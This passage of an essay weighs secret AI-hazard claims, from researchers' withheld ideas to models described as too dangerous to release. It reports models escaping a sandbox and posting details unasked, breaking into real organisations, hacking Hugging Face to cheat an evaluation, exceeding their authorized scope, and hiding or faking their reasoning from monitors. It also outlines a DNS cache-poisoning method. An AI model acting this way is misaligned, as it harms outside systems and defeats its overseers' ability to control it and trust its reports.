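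This is the status-seeker's problem from signaling theory, where a claim takes no effort to make and nobody can check it, so others have no record to judge. Millidge also describes how honest people come to be mistaken. A researcher who thinks an idea is dangerous doesn't want to pursue it, so a long literature search to see whether it is new seems wasted. He also doesn't test it, partly because experiments are laborious and partly because colleagues look down on work that could make AI more powerful. If the idea is old or doesn't work, he never finds out, and he concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

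Millidge says people often told him they had ideas that were extremely hazardous and might substantially advance AI. When he later learned what the ideas were, he found that machine learning researchers had published them years before, with very mixed evidence that they worked. Even an unpublished idea may be an obvious one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned, since journals and conferences rarely accept negative results.

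If he is right, the earlier estimate that one in eight sincere speakers is a holder was too high. Suppose instead that one idea in five works, one in four of those is new, and one in four of those is dangerous. Then only one sincere speaker in eighty is a holder, and even a listener who could rule out every liar should put the chance that a given speaker is a holder at 1.25%.

He also described harm inside organizations. Secret projects became a mark of rank because senior people had access to more of them. Colleagues who couldn't discuss their work lost the chance to have someone spot a mistake. A leader could defend a decision by citing reasons too hazardous to share with staff, and a cynical one could use the same excuse to isolate employees or threaten a whistleblower. He said he had observed these abuses but described no particular case.

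#### Four conditions

Millidge proposed that people should make a hazard claim only when they have strong empirical evidence that four things are true:

- The idea substantially advances AI capabilities, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
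- It has no particular use for safety, so that keeping it secret loses nothing on that side.

Three of these conditions correspond to the ways a sincere speaker can be wrong. The safety condition concerns whether secrecy is worthwhile, so a claim could fail it and still be true. The NeurIPS threshold is surprisingly low, because half of the conference's papers are better than the median and their authors published them.

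If speakers followed these rules, hazard claims would become much rarer and much more reliable. But a listener can't check whether a speaker has followed them, because the evidence is as secret as the idea, and a pretender can claim to have run the experiments. The rules therefore restrain honest speakers, but they help a listener mainly when someone she trusts has seen the results.

### The reply from people who want secrecy

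Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, replied to Millidge in a comment. He accepted that the conditions might have helped where Millidge worked, but he didn't think they should apply in general.

Byrnes objected most strongly to the demand that an idea work at scale. He compared present AI systems to airplanes and some future, far more capable kind to rockets that nobody has built yet. Early rockets would perform worse than airplanes, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all, because somebody would still have to invent the fuel. Inventing the fuel would be real progress, but no test against airplanes would reveal it. Byrnes thought the most hazardous AI research might be the work of obscure theoretical neuroscientists, whose models do nothing impressive but help explain how the brain works.

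If he is right, some of the most dangerous ideas can't be demonstrated, and a listener who insists on a demonstration will miss them. But the argument doesn't help her identify them, because an idea whose importance will become clear only when someone finds the missing pieces looks the same as an idea that will never work.

Byrnes also thought that the hazard depends on who is speaking. Somebody has probably already proposed the coming breakthrough, and most people ignored it. An unknown person who proposes it again will probably be ignored too, even if they are right. The same idea could have much more effect coming from a famous researcher in a keynote speech, or from somebody who publishes working code. An obscure speaker who says that an idea is too dangerous to mention is therefore making two doubtful claims, that the idea is right and that people would listen.

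When deciding whether to publish an idea, he would ask whether other researchers are likely to find and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, its discoverer can often work on something else in the meantime, and loses little if the idea was wrong. Nobody has to announce a secret to follow this advice.

In 2024, Tamsin Leake asked people to stop publishing AI research at all, including research meant to make AI safer. Leake argued that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so nearly any insight will help the builders more. Small contributions count too, Leake argued, because many of them add up. Leake judged research by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, and thought very little of it does. Leake suggested that trusted researchers could talk privately, but conceded that no system for doing so existed and suggested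 that people keep their ideas to themselves until one did.

Leake and Millidge disagree about how well the AI field uses available ideas. Millidge thinks so many people work on capabilities that they have tried most simple ideas, and that a published idea nobody uses is therefore probably no good. Leake thinks hardly anyone directs their attention efficiently, and that reminding people of a published idea can do damage. Conjecture's rule about published techniques rests on the same belief. Millidge's experience shows that many of the secrets he learned weren't new, but it is weaker evidence that they were harmless, because a neglected idea can become important when somebody applies it at a larger scale.

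None of these arguments for secrecy supports making a hazard claim. Leake rejected the excuse that a writer had labeled an idea as frightening, because the label still points people toward the powerful idea. A person who followed Leake's advice would say nothing. Advocates and critics of secrecy therefore have different reasons to disapprove of someone who tells an audience about a secret and then declines to explain it.

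### Unshared reasons for thinking that AGI is near

In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticized the case for expecting AGI soon. She described conversations in which people said that some rival would soon build AGI, that their own side therefore had to build it first, and that they had to discuss strategy in private so that rivals wouldn't get the wrong ideas. She thought these claims generally had little evidence behind them and rested on frightening stories.

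A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that this wasn't a fair description of MIRI. He gave a reason for withholding ideas that doesn't depend on rivalry. If someone expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together well, explaining the forecast gives other people the idea of combining them. He acknowledged that a forecaster who keeps quiet might not learn that others have already tried the combination and found that it doesn't work. He thought private discussion would catch some of these mistakes and saw no proof that public discussion would catch many more.

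Another participant suggested a compromise. A forecaster can publish her probabilities and say how much of her confidence comes from technical views she won't share and how much from ordinary reasoning she will. Suppose she says that there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and that public arguments alone would have brought her to 20%. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4, so her listeners know how strong the secret evidence would have to be. They can accept the public part and decide separately whether she is likely to know anything that justifies a factor of 4.

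Someone arguing on Taylor's side accepted secrecy about specific technical details but not about strategy. A defender of secrecy answered that a researcher may be unable to explain even why a topic is dangerous, that distrusting her would punish an honest person for what she knows, and that pressure to explain might harm her research. The reply was that she can still give an abstract argument, describe a historical parallel, or tell a third person whom both sides trust, and that someone who refuses all of these should expect to lose credibility. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a trusted third person is available.

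The MIRI employee's best example was the Space Shuttle. In his account, the American government said that the shuttle would save money, which it obviously wouldn't. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have some secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready. He told the story to show that strategy can reveal secrets. But in his version there was no secret use, so the story also shows people spending heavily because they assumed that unexplained confidence must have a good hidden reason.

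### Paying for secret work without obeying it

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay revived the argument in 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment but should still try to improve its tiny chance of survival. Soon afterward, a participant called Jess, probably Taylor, posted an edited chat with a friend, Ben, and an anonymous person, X. X had once assumed that MIRI had private information behind its forecasts of short timelines, but came to believe that its leaders were mostly repeating estimates to each other. If so, each of them might have counted a colleague's estimate as independent evidence when it was partly based on their own.

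X offered no proof, and Jess corrected part of the account, saying Yudkowsky and Soares had previously thought they personally had some relevant insights. But Jess said nobody could check their work because they withheld those insights as dangerous, and "it looks like a lot of nothing from the outside." Jess also warned that all these points would be hard to argue convincingly.

A commenter then asked how anyone can fund research that is too dangerous to share. As the commenter understood it, Yudkowsky had shown insight in his public writing and had then more or less received tenure from effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much AI safety work. The commenter thought this was reasonable. Donors could support such people, whom the commenter called "sorcerers," without accepting opinions or instructions based on work the sorcerers won't show. This is socially difficult because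 people tend to treat someone with a secure and respected position as an authority.

The reply accepted tenure but was much harsher about the secrets. It argued that, without further evidence, outsiders should put "~0 chance" on a particular researcher having secrets likely to produce AGI. Many people in AI claim to have such secrets, and some have fairly impressive achievements, but these fall far short of what the claim requires. Claiming to have such secrets is narrower than claiming to know something hazardous, since someone could easily know a dangerous fact without being able to build AGI.

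The two positions are compatible because funding a thinker can require less confidence than deferring to them. Suppose a proven thinker's private work has a 5% chance of producing something worth $10 million. Its expected value is $500,000, so a $200,000 grant is a good bet. But if the same thinker claims to have secret reasons for believing a rival project is hopeless, and a donor has only 5% confidence in those reasons, canceling the rival's grant would be a bad bet.

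The reply named three ways to give outsiders evidence of a secret without revealing it:

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration of what the secret makes possible | The idea works | Byrnes's unfinished rockets have nothing to demonstrate, and a display can give rivals a clue |
| An evaluation by a third party who keeps the secret | The idea is sound and new, if the evaluator is competent | Each evaluator is another possible leak |
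| Public work that is impressive in the same way as the secret | The speaker is capable of having such an idea | It doesn't show that the speaker has one now |

A listener who starts from a very low prior needs a lot of such evidence. If she puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, and each of the three kinds of evidence is 20 times as likely from a holder as from anyone else, all three together multiply her odds by 8,000 and bring her to about 44%. This assumes that the three are independent, which they may not be in practice, since an evaluator who knows about a researcher's excellent public work may be inclined to like the secret idea.

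Public work also has to resemble the secret closely to support a claim to know it. Yudkowsky's writing about why AI would be hard to align is evidence that he understands that problem. It is much weaker evidence that he knows how to build AGI, the subject of the ideas he withheld from Richard Ngo.

Outside evaluation looks like the most useful of the three, and Conjecture's panel of trusted outsiders was a version of it. Millidge doubted that it could grow. He expected a small group of insiders to be overwhelmed by requests, and noted that newcomers produce most of a field's discoveries. If 400 researchers each submitted one idea a year, and each idea took a week to test and check against the literature, the work would occupy about eight reviewers full time. Paying them would be easy enough, but it would be harder to find eight people who are expert in AI capabilities, trusted by everyone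 and willing to spend their careers reviewing ideas.

### A tally that nobody has published

All of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Soares was defending his own institute's policy, Millidge was criticizing norms he had worked under, and Taylor had left MIRI. If Jess is Taylor, the 2019 and 2022 criticisms come partly from the same person. Their accounts show how hazard claims can go wrong, but not how often they do.

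Millidge's "many times" is probably the best evidence of frequency, but his sample is unavoidably biased. He could judge only the ideas that people eventually told him, and they would have been more willing to reveal an idea once they no longer thought it was dangerous. If 20% of secret ideas are real hazards, and people reveal 10% of those and half of the duds, then about 95% of the ideas he heard would be duds, compared with 80% of all secret ideas. Advocates of secrecy can't cite their best examples, which would be ideas that really were dangerous.

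An organization could report how its withheld ideas turned out without revealing them. Conjecture's policy calls for a written record of each secret or private project and of who knows about it. After five years, the policy's coordinator could use these records to check which ideas had appeared in print or failed in tests, and publish only the totals. Ideas that still seemed dangerous would remain uncertain, but listeners would learn a great deal from the share of secrets that had proved old or wrong.

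A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser suggested that, if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still describe the others and give their costs. For the dangerous ones, it could say how many hours they took, what class of project they were, whether they were still running and whether they had led to anything. An employee replied that the comment probably overstated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said that this fear was why MIRI had adopted its closed policy, but that the lack of a complete public list of outputs and budgets had other causes.

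## Public cases: AI models described as too dangerous to release

When an AI company says it has built a model too dangerous to release, its secret is a working system rather than an idea. The company usually lets some outsiders use the model, and it often releases the model or a successor later. Listeners therefore rarely have to wonder whether the model exists, but they still have to judge whether the company believes its own warning and whether the model is as dangerous as the company says. The company also has more to gain from such a claim than a researcher does, because warning that a product is too powerful advertises it.

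### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, then the largest language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to continue a passage. According to The Decoder's *More OpenAI advances to make ChatGPT seem like a "boring toy"*, OpenAI held back the full version because it feared a flood of fake news. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and then larger ones. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full version, with 1,558 million parameters, in a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It released the full version in November.

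OpenAI gave up little by delaying GPT-2's release, since it wasn't selling the model, and the announcement brought it international attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." His institute had also adopted a staged release for its own language model, Grover.

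Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one with the staged release of GPT-2. A company with that aim has reason to withhold even a harmless model, so the decision was weak evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It added that it couldn't know of every threat and that a determined group could build a similar model anyway. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) noted that anyone could by then train a model of that class from scratch for about $20. Looking back in 2024, Clark compared predictions about AI to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

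OpenAI and its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, later disagreed about whether the company's caution over GPT-2 had been a mistake. In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its thinking on safety that linked the caution to an outdated assumption that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage said that none of the caution had rested on that assumption and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time (Fortune, 2025). He worried that the company now wanted "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would hold anything back.

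Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have moved in the same direction. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he regrets making AI seem "scary," though he was talking about AI in general, not GPT-2 in particular.

Critics of later warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. One false alarm should reduce a company's credibility only a little, because a careful company will act on many dangers that turn out not to be real. Suppose a careful company's warnings are right 30% of the time and a publicity seeker's are right 5% of the time. A listener who starts out 50% confident that a company is careful should be 42% confident after one false alarm and 23% confident after four in a row.

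### The delay of Claude

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but didn't release it. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of that decision.

In a 2023 study, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used this delay to show how a company can signal its intentions. CSET used the same four types of cost that Patell and Guest later did. It counted the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it couldn't recover later. It considered the delay a more successful signal than the report on risks and testing that OpenAI published with GPT-4.

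The delay is a weaker signal than this suggests. A company that thinks its chatbot is harmless loses the same sales by waiting as one that thinks it is dangerous, so the cost alone doesn't show which the company believes. Amodei's later estimate of the cost also exaggerates what Anthropic knowingly gave up, because hardly anyone predicted how popular ChatGPT would be. But Anthropic got little attention for the delay when it happened, so publicity probably wasn't the reason for it.

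Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board. She later said that the paper had enraged Altman and that he lied to other board members to try to force her out. Fortune (2024) reported her account and got no response from OpenAI. If her account is right, Altman thought a competitor's reputation for caution was worth fighting over. A company may then value such a reputation enough to delay a release for it, even if it doesn't think the delay is necessary.

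### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar models. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, worked with Anthropic directly in a program called Project Glasswing.

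Anthropic gave much more detail than most people who make hazard claims. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The researchers also gave their models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for exploits, which are programs that make use of a flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

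However, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify" and published digital fingerprints of some of the hidden reports so that readers could check the reports later.

#### The case that it was marketing

Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing." He runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, so he had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Within ten days of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had also said that its own GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for general release.

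Commentators with less at stake made the same complaint. Parmy Olson, in a column titled *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* in The Straits Times, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. She recalled that OpenAI had eventually released GPT-2 and that its warning had mainly made people more curious about the company. She also cited research dating back to the 1940s that found speakers can be more persuasive when they admit a weakness in their argument. A company that talks about the dangers of its product may likewise seem more honest and sell more of it. But Olson conceded that she couldn't tell how much Anthropic was exaggerating without examining the model.

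Some of the same people were behind both warnings. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Clark's policy team decided to withhold it, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Clark later helped found Anthropic. Amodei and Clark had therefore seen how much attention such a warning attracts, but they had also spent seven years thinking about how to release dangerous models.

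Anthropic had a lot to gain from the attention. An opinion article in Mint said the company was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. If the announcement made investors value the company 1% higher, its owners gained $9 billion. Anthropic promised participants $100 million in free use of the model, which equaled about 29 hours of its revenue at the time, $30 billion a year.

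#### What Anthropic gave up

The same article argued that Anthropic had lost revenue by withholding the model, which suggested that it believed its warning. It also argued that a company looking for publicity would have released the model widely. The second argument is less convincing, because the article also said that holding the model back got Anthropic press coverage that "money just can't buy".

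Lost revenue is good evidence only if the loss was large. Suppose a company gains 5 if listeners believe its warning. Releasing a dangerous model would cost it 6 in lawsuits and damage it wants to avoid, while releasing a harmless one would cost it nothing. Whether the company withholds the model then depends on the sales it would lose.

| Sales lost by withholding | Company with a dangerous model | Company with a harmless model |
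|---|---|---|
| 12 | Releases it, since withholding would lose 1 | Releases it, since withholding would lose 7 |
| 8 | Withholds it and gains 3 | Releases it, since withholding would lose 3 |
| 2 | Withholds it and gains 9 | Withholds it and gains 3 if listeners believe the warning |

In the last row, companies with harmless models copy the warning until listeners think a withheld model is only 40% likely to be dangerous. At that point, belief in the warning is worth 2 to these companies, the same amount they lose in sales.

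Anthropic's loss may have been small. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the company was already short of computing power and had cut usage limits during busy hours. A leaked draft announcement, which the newsletter couldn't verify in full, described the model as "very expensive for us to serve." Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, five times its prices for Opus 4.6. If the model also needed five times as much computing power, Anthropic would have earned the same amount per chip from either model and lost almost nothing by selling only Opus.

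Withholding the model also kept it from competitors. Understanding AI notes that rivals copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months of its release. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a risky model if another company caught up, so the company was least likely to withhold a model when customers could get something similar elsewhere. As with Google DeepMind's embargo, these were all good reasons to delay even a harmless model, so outsiders can't infer much about Anthropic's beliefs from the delay.

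#### Rivals and officials who took it seriously

A second article in Mint found Anthropic's warning more credible because competitors, especially Google, had joined the project. Google had an interest in exposing an empty claim and the expertise to recognize one. But joining cost it little, since Anthropic was giving participants free use of the model. Even a skeptical company would accept a free chance to look for flaws in its own software, and might want a close look at a rival's best model. Google's participation would be stronger evidence if it had continued after the free credit ran out, when the model cost five times as much as Opus.

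U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an emergency meeting about the risk. The meeting would be separate evidence of the danger if they had tested the model or seen independent test results, but if they were relying on Anthropic's account, it shows only that they believed it.

The most frightening story about the model came from a safety test. Anthropic's researchers put an early version in a sandbox, a secure environment with no internet access, and asked it to escape and send a message to their colleague Sam Bowman. It did, and Bowman got the email while eating a sandwich in a park. It also posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. According to the opinion article in Mint, a company trying to sell a product would have kept this quiet. The story was one of the details the press repeated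 most, and it could help or hurt sales. Buyers might well worry about a model that acts without permission, but the escape also makes the model sound remarkably capable.

#### A highlight reel

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie took a middle position in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security. They thought withholding the model was "evidence of seriousness" and the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged. But they complained that Anthropic had shown the public only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes."

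They most wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Anthropic had said that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic's researchers had sorted the reports first and sent the contractors only the most severe, so the figure doesn't show how many of the original reports were false. If an expert needs four hours to check each report, finding a real flaw takes 40 hours on average when nine in ten reports are false, and about four and a half when one in ten is. The model would be much less useful to an untrained attacker if most of its reports were false.

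Most of the flaws Anthropic described involved memory errors, which a standard program can confirm automatically by running the software and detecting the error. In tests on FFmpeg, widely used video-processing software, Anthropic's researchers hadn't yet seen a false report. This is reassuring about memory errors, but some other kinds of flaws are harder to confirm automatically.

The Firefox result also looks less impressive on closer inspection. Understanding AI points out that the 181 exploits defeated only one of the browser's several layers of defense, so none could have taken over a user's computer. Most also relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers tested the model on a version of Firefox without those flaws, it generally made only partial progress, though it still did far better than Opus 4.6.

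Schneier and Lie also worried about software that Anthropic had not examined. They expected the model to do best on widely used programs like those in its training data, and worse on the software in medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness there. The 50 organizations mostly make widely used software, so outsiders would learn little about that danger from their experience. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

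#### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview and judged it better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks. The institute had no product to sell and chose its own tasks, so the complaint that developers publish only their best results doesn't apply to its verdict. However, a simulated network is usually easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

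According to Schneier and Lie, the security company Aisle used smaller, cheaper models that were already public to reproduce many of the examples that Anthropic had published. This is evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't as far ahead as it seemed, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. If anyone can find these flaws with a cheap public model, attackers can too, and withholding Mythos Preview does less to stop them.

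Reproducing a published example is also much easier than finding it. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD with a thousand runs, which cost almost $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Someone who knows where the flaw is doesn't need the other 999 runs. For a fair comparison, Aisle would have to give its smaller models entire programs without hints and count the false reports along with the real ones.

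Ten days after the announcement, a reader commented on the essay that he saw no flood of fixes for critical flaws, and therefore no evidence for Anthropic's claims. But Anthropic allowed software makers up to 135 days before it would publish a flaw, so most of the evidence could not have appeared by then.

#### After the announcement

Tech Trenches, a newsletter written by one person, reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The report may be wrong in its details, but sharing the model with 50 organizations made a leak more likely than confining it to small groups would have, as Conjecture did with its secrets.

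In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for two successors named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Marcus said the companies had been repeating a pattern of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. He is right about the sequence, but it doesn't show that the warnings were false. An honest company that delays a model until defenders are ready will also warn people, attract attention and then release the model. Hype and honest caution both predict the release, so it shouldn't make a listener favor either explanation.

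An accident that summer is better evidence. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes a similar case at OpenAI, where models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Neither case involved Mythos Preview, and some of the victims may have had poor security. But the cases show that models of this class can break into real systems, and the companies had little reason to invent incidents that embarrassed them.

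### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and said, "Take our word for it" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). This was an almost perfect example of cheap talk because the claim flattered the company and came with no evidence, although listeners could check it if the models came out.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This warning is more credible than Anthropic's in April. A model that can hack almost anything sounds impressive, while one that exceeds its instructions sounds unreliable, so OpenAI had less to gain from making it up. It also gave up a release planned for October.

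Altman had also made it harder for himself to release the model. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) describes an August interview with TIME in which he acknowledged "missteps" and put safety ahead of momentum. In CSET's terms, he had tied his hands, because releasing an unruly model two months later would have made him look hypocritical.

But a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Businesses don't want an assistant that does things they haven't authorized, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public after a run of security incidents. It might have shelved the model for those reasons even if it had thought the risk to the world was small. Outsiders also had less evidence than in April, when 50 organizations could try Mythos Preview.

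### Warnings from unnamed employees

In the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or made up a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

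The headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release," but the only researcher Mills quoted made a weaker claim. He or she said that if companies kept making models much smarter, the models would eventually "be able to trick us successfully." This is a prediction about future systems, which someone could make without having seen any secret test. Mills also wrote that the internal models hadn't yet surpassed humans in virtually every field.

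#### What anonymity does to the cost

Anonymity greatly reduces what a person risks by making a claim. Suppose an employee would lose a job worth 100 to her if she spoke under her own name, but the company would have only a 5% chance of identifying her if she spoke anonymously. Anonymity cuts her expected loss from 100 to 5. Sincere people who couldn't afford to resign can then speak, so outsiders hear from more people who may have seen something. But the lower risk also makes an anonymous claim much weaker evidence of sincerity than a public resignation like Jacob Coxon's.

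Anonymity also removes some rewards. A person who wants to be admired for knowing a terrible secret gets only a private thrill from a newspaper article that doesn't name him. If anonymous attention were worth nothing to him, he would have no reason to take even a 5% risk of losing his job. Most people seeking status would therefore not make such a claim anonymously.

An employee who advocates a halt to training, whatever the tests show, can influence lawmakers about as well without being named. If she values that influence at 8, she will speak anonymously when the harm to her is 5, though she would not have spoken if it were 100. Anonymous claims are therefore likely to come from people who care about the outcome, some because of what they have seen and others because of what they already believed.

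An unnamed speaker also has no public record that a false claim could damage, but the reporter does, and she normally knows who her sources are. She can confirm that a source works where he says he does and ask others whether they remember the same events. This makes her a witness, somewhat like John Tate at the *Physical Review*. But Tate's reviewers could read the papers and judge whether they were right, while a reporter usually can't test an unreleased model.

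#### Counting two dozen sources

How much evidence two dozen sources provide depends heavily on whether their accounts are independent, as with the rumors about cryptography. Suppose each source's account is 1.5 times as likely if the models really are uncontrollable. If all 24 accounts were independent, they would multiply the odds by almost 17,000 and raise a 5% prior to 99.9%. If they all came from the same three test results, they would multiply the odds by only about 3.4 and raise the prior to 15%. People who take part in the same internal debates have probably seen many of the same results.

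The two companies together also employ several thousand people, and in a group that size a reporter can find two dozen who hold almost any opinion. Some of the sources were outside the companies. The number of sources is therefore weaker evidence than what they described. A claim that models invent a false account of their reasoning is specific enough for an independent tester with access to the models to check.

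Public evidence already supported part of the report. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. These results support the claim that unreleased models are much more capable, but they don't show whether people can control them. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence on that question.

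Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some Anthropic employees had already expressed similar concerns under their own names. In September, the company's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." The unnamed employees' descriptions of what happened in the tests therefore added more than their statements that they were afraid.

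#### Investors and lawmakers

By then Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to investors, listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This warning doesn't reveal much about what Anthropic believes, because a company can be sued for leaving out a risk that later hurts investors but rarely suffers for listing an unnecessary one.

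IBTimes UK, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that Anthropic's shares first fell below their original price in premarket trading on the day of Mills's article. The fall might suggest that frightening stories aren't reliably good for business, but a single day's premarket price is poor evidence either way, since other news could have moved it.

Politicians responded to the report immediately. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, and Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees." Casar's proposal would make the claims better evidence because lying to Congress is a crime, so a witness who exaggerated would risk much more than an unnamed source does. A committee could hear the technical details in a closed session, and members could ask each witness which tests she had seen and which she had only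 heard about.

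## Checkable cases: evidence for a secret that stays secret

A closed hearing protects a secret by limiting who hears it. The public still has to trust the committee's account, which is usually more reliable than the speaker's. People with secrets have also supported their claims by briefing critics in private, publishing a code that can later be checked against a hidden text, and giving a mathematical proof that reveals only its conclusion.

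### Briefing the doubters

Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. A server that looks up a name attaches an ID number to its question and accepts the first reply with the same number. There are only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker can guess the right one and reply with a false address, which could send the server's users to a fake bank website, for example.

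Specialists had known this for years but thought the risk was modest because, after a failed guess, the server stored the real answer and might not ask about that name again for hours. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could make the server ask about an endless series of nonexistent names in the same domain. Each name gave the attacker another chance to guess, and one correct guess could redirect the whole domain.

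Kaminsky told the major software makers privately, and on July 8 Microsoft, Cisco and others released fixes together. He announced that there was a flaw, promised to explain it at a conference in August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then.

Several specialists suspected that Kaminsky was publicizing the old problem again. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the fix was a precaution that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had recommended years earlier. Two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security and Dino Dai Zovi, retracted their doubts after Kaminsky explained the flaw to them by phone in confidence. Ptacek told his readers that Kaminsky had been right and he had been wrong.

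A retraction like this is hard to fake because the critic can judge the secret and changing his mind embarrasses him. Suppose a competent critic would retract after 90% of briefings about a real flaw and 5% of briefings about a worthless one. One retraction would raise a listener's belief that the flaw is real from 5% to 49%, and two independent retractions would raise it to about 94%. A friend of the speaker might endorse half of the worthless flaws, so his endorsement would raise that belief only to about 9%.

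The secret didn't last until the conference. On July 21, another researcher publicly guessed most of the method. Matasano, the company of one of the men Kaminsky had briefed, then posted a full explanation, apparently by accident. It soon took the post down, but others had copied it, and attack tools appeared within days.

This method also needs a critic who can judge the secret quickly. Ptacek could do so in one phone call because the flaw follows from the public rules of DNS. An idea about how to build AGI might take months of experiments to judge. The most qualified critics may also be the riskiest to tell. Eliezer Yudkowsky could have explained his ideas in confidence to Richard Ngo, who doubted him and was qualified to judge them, but Ngo worked at a company trying to build AGI.

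### Sealing a text

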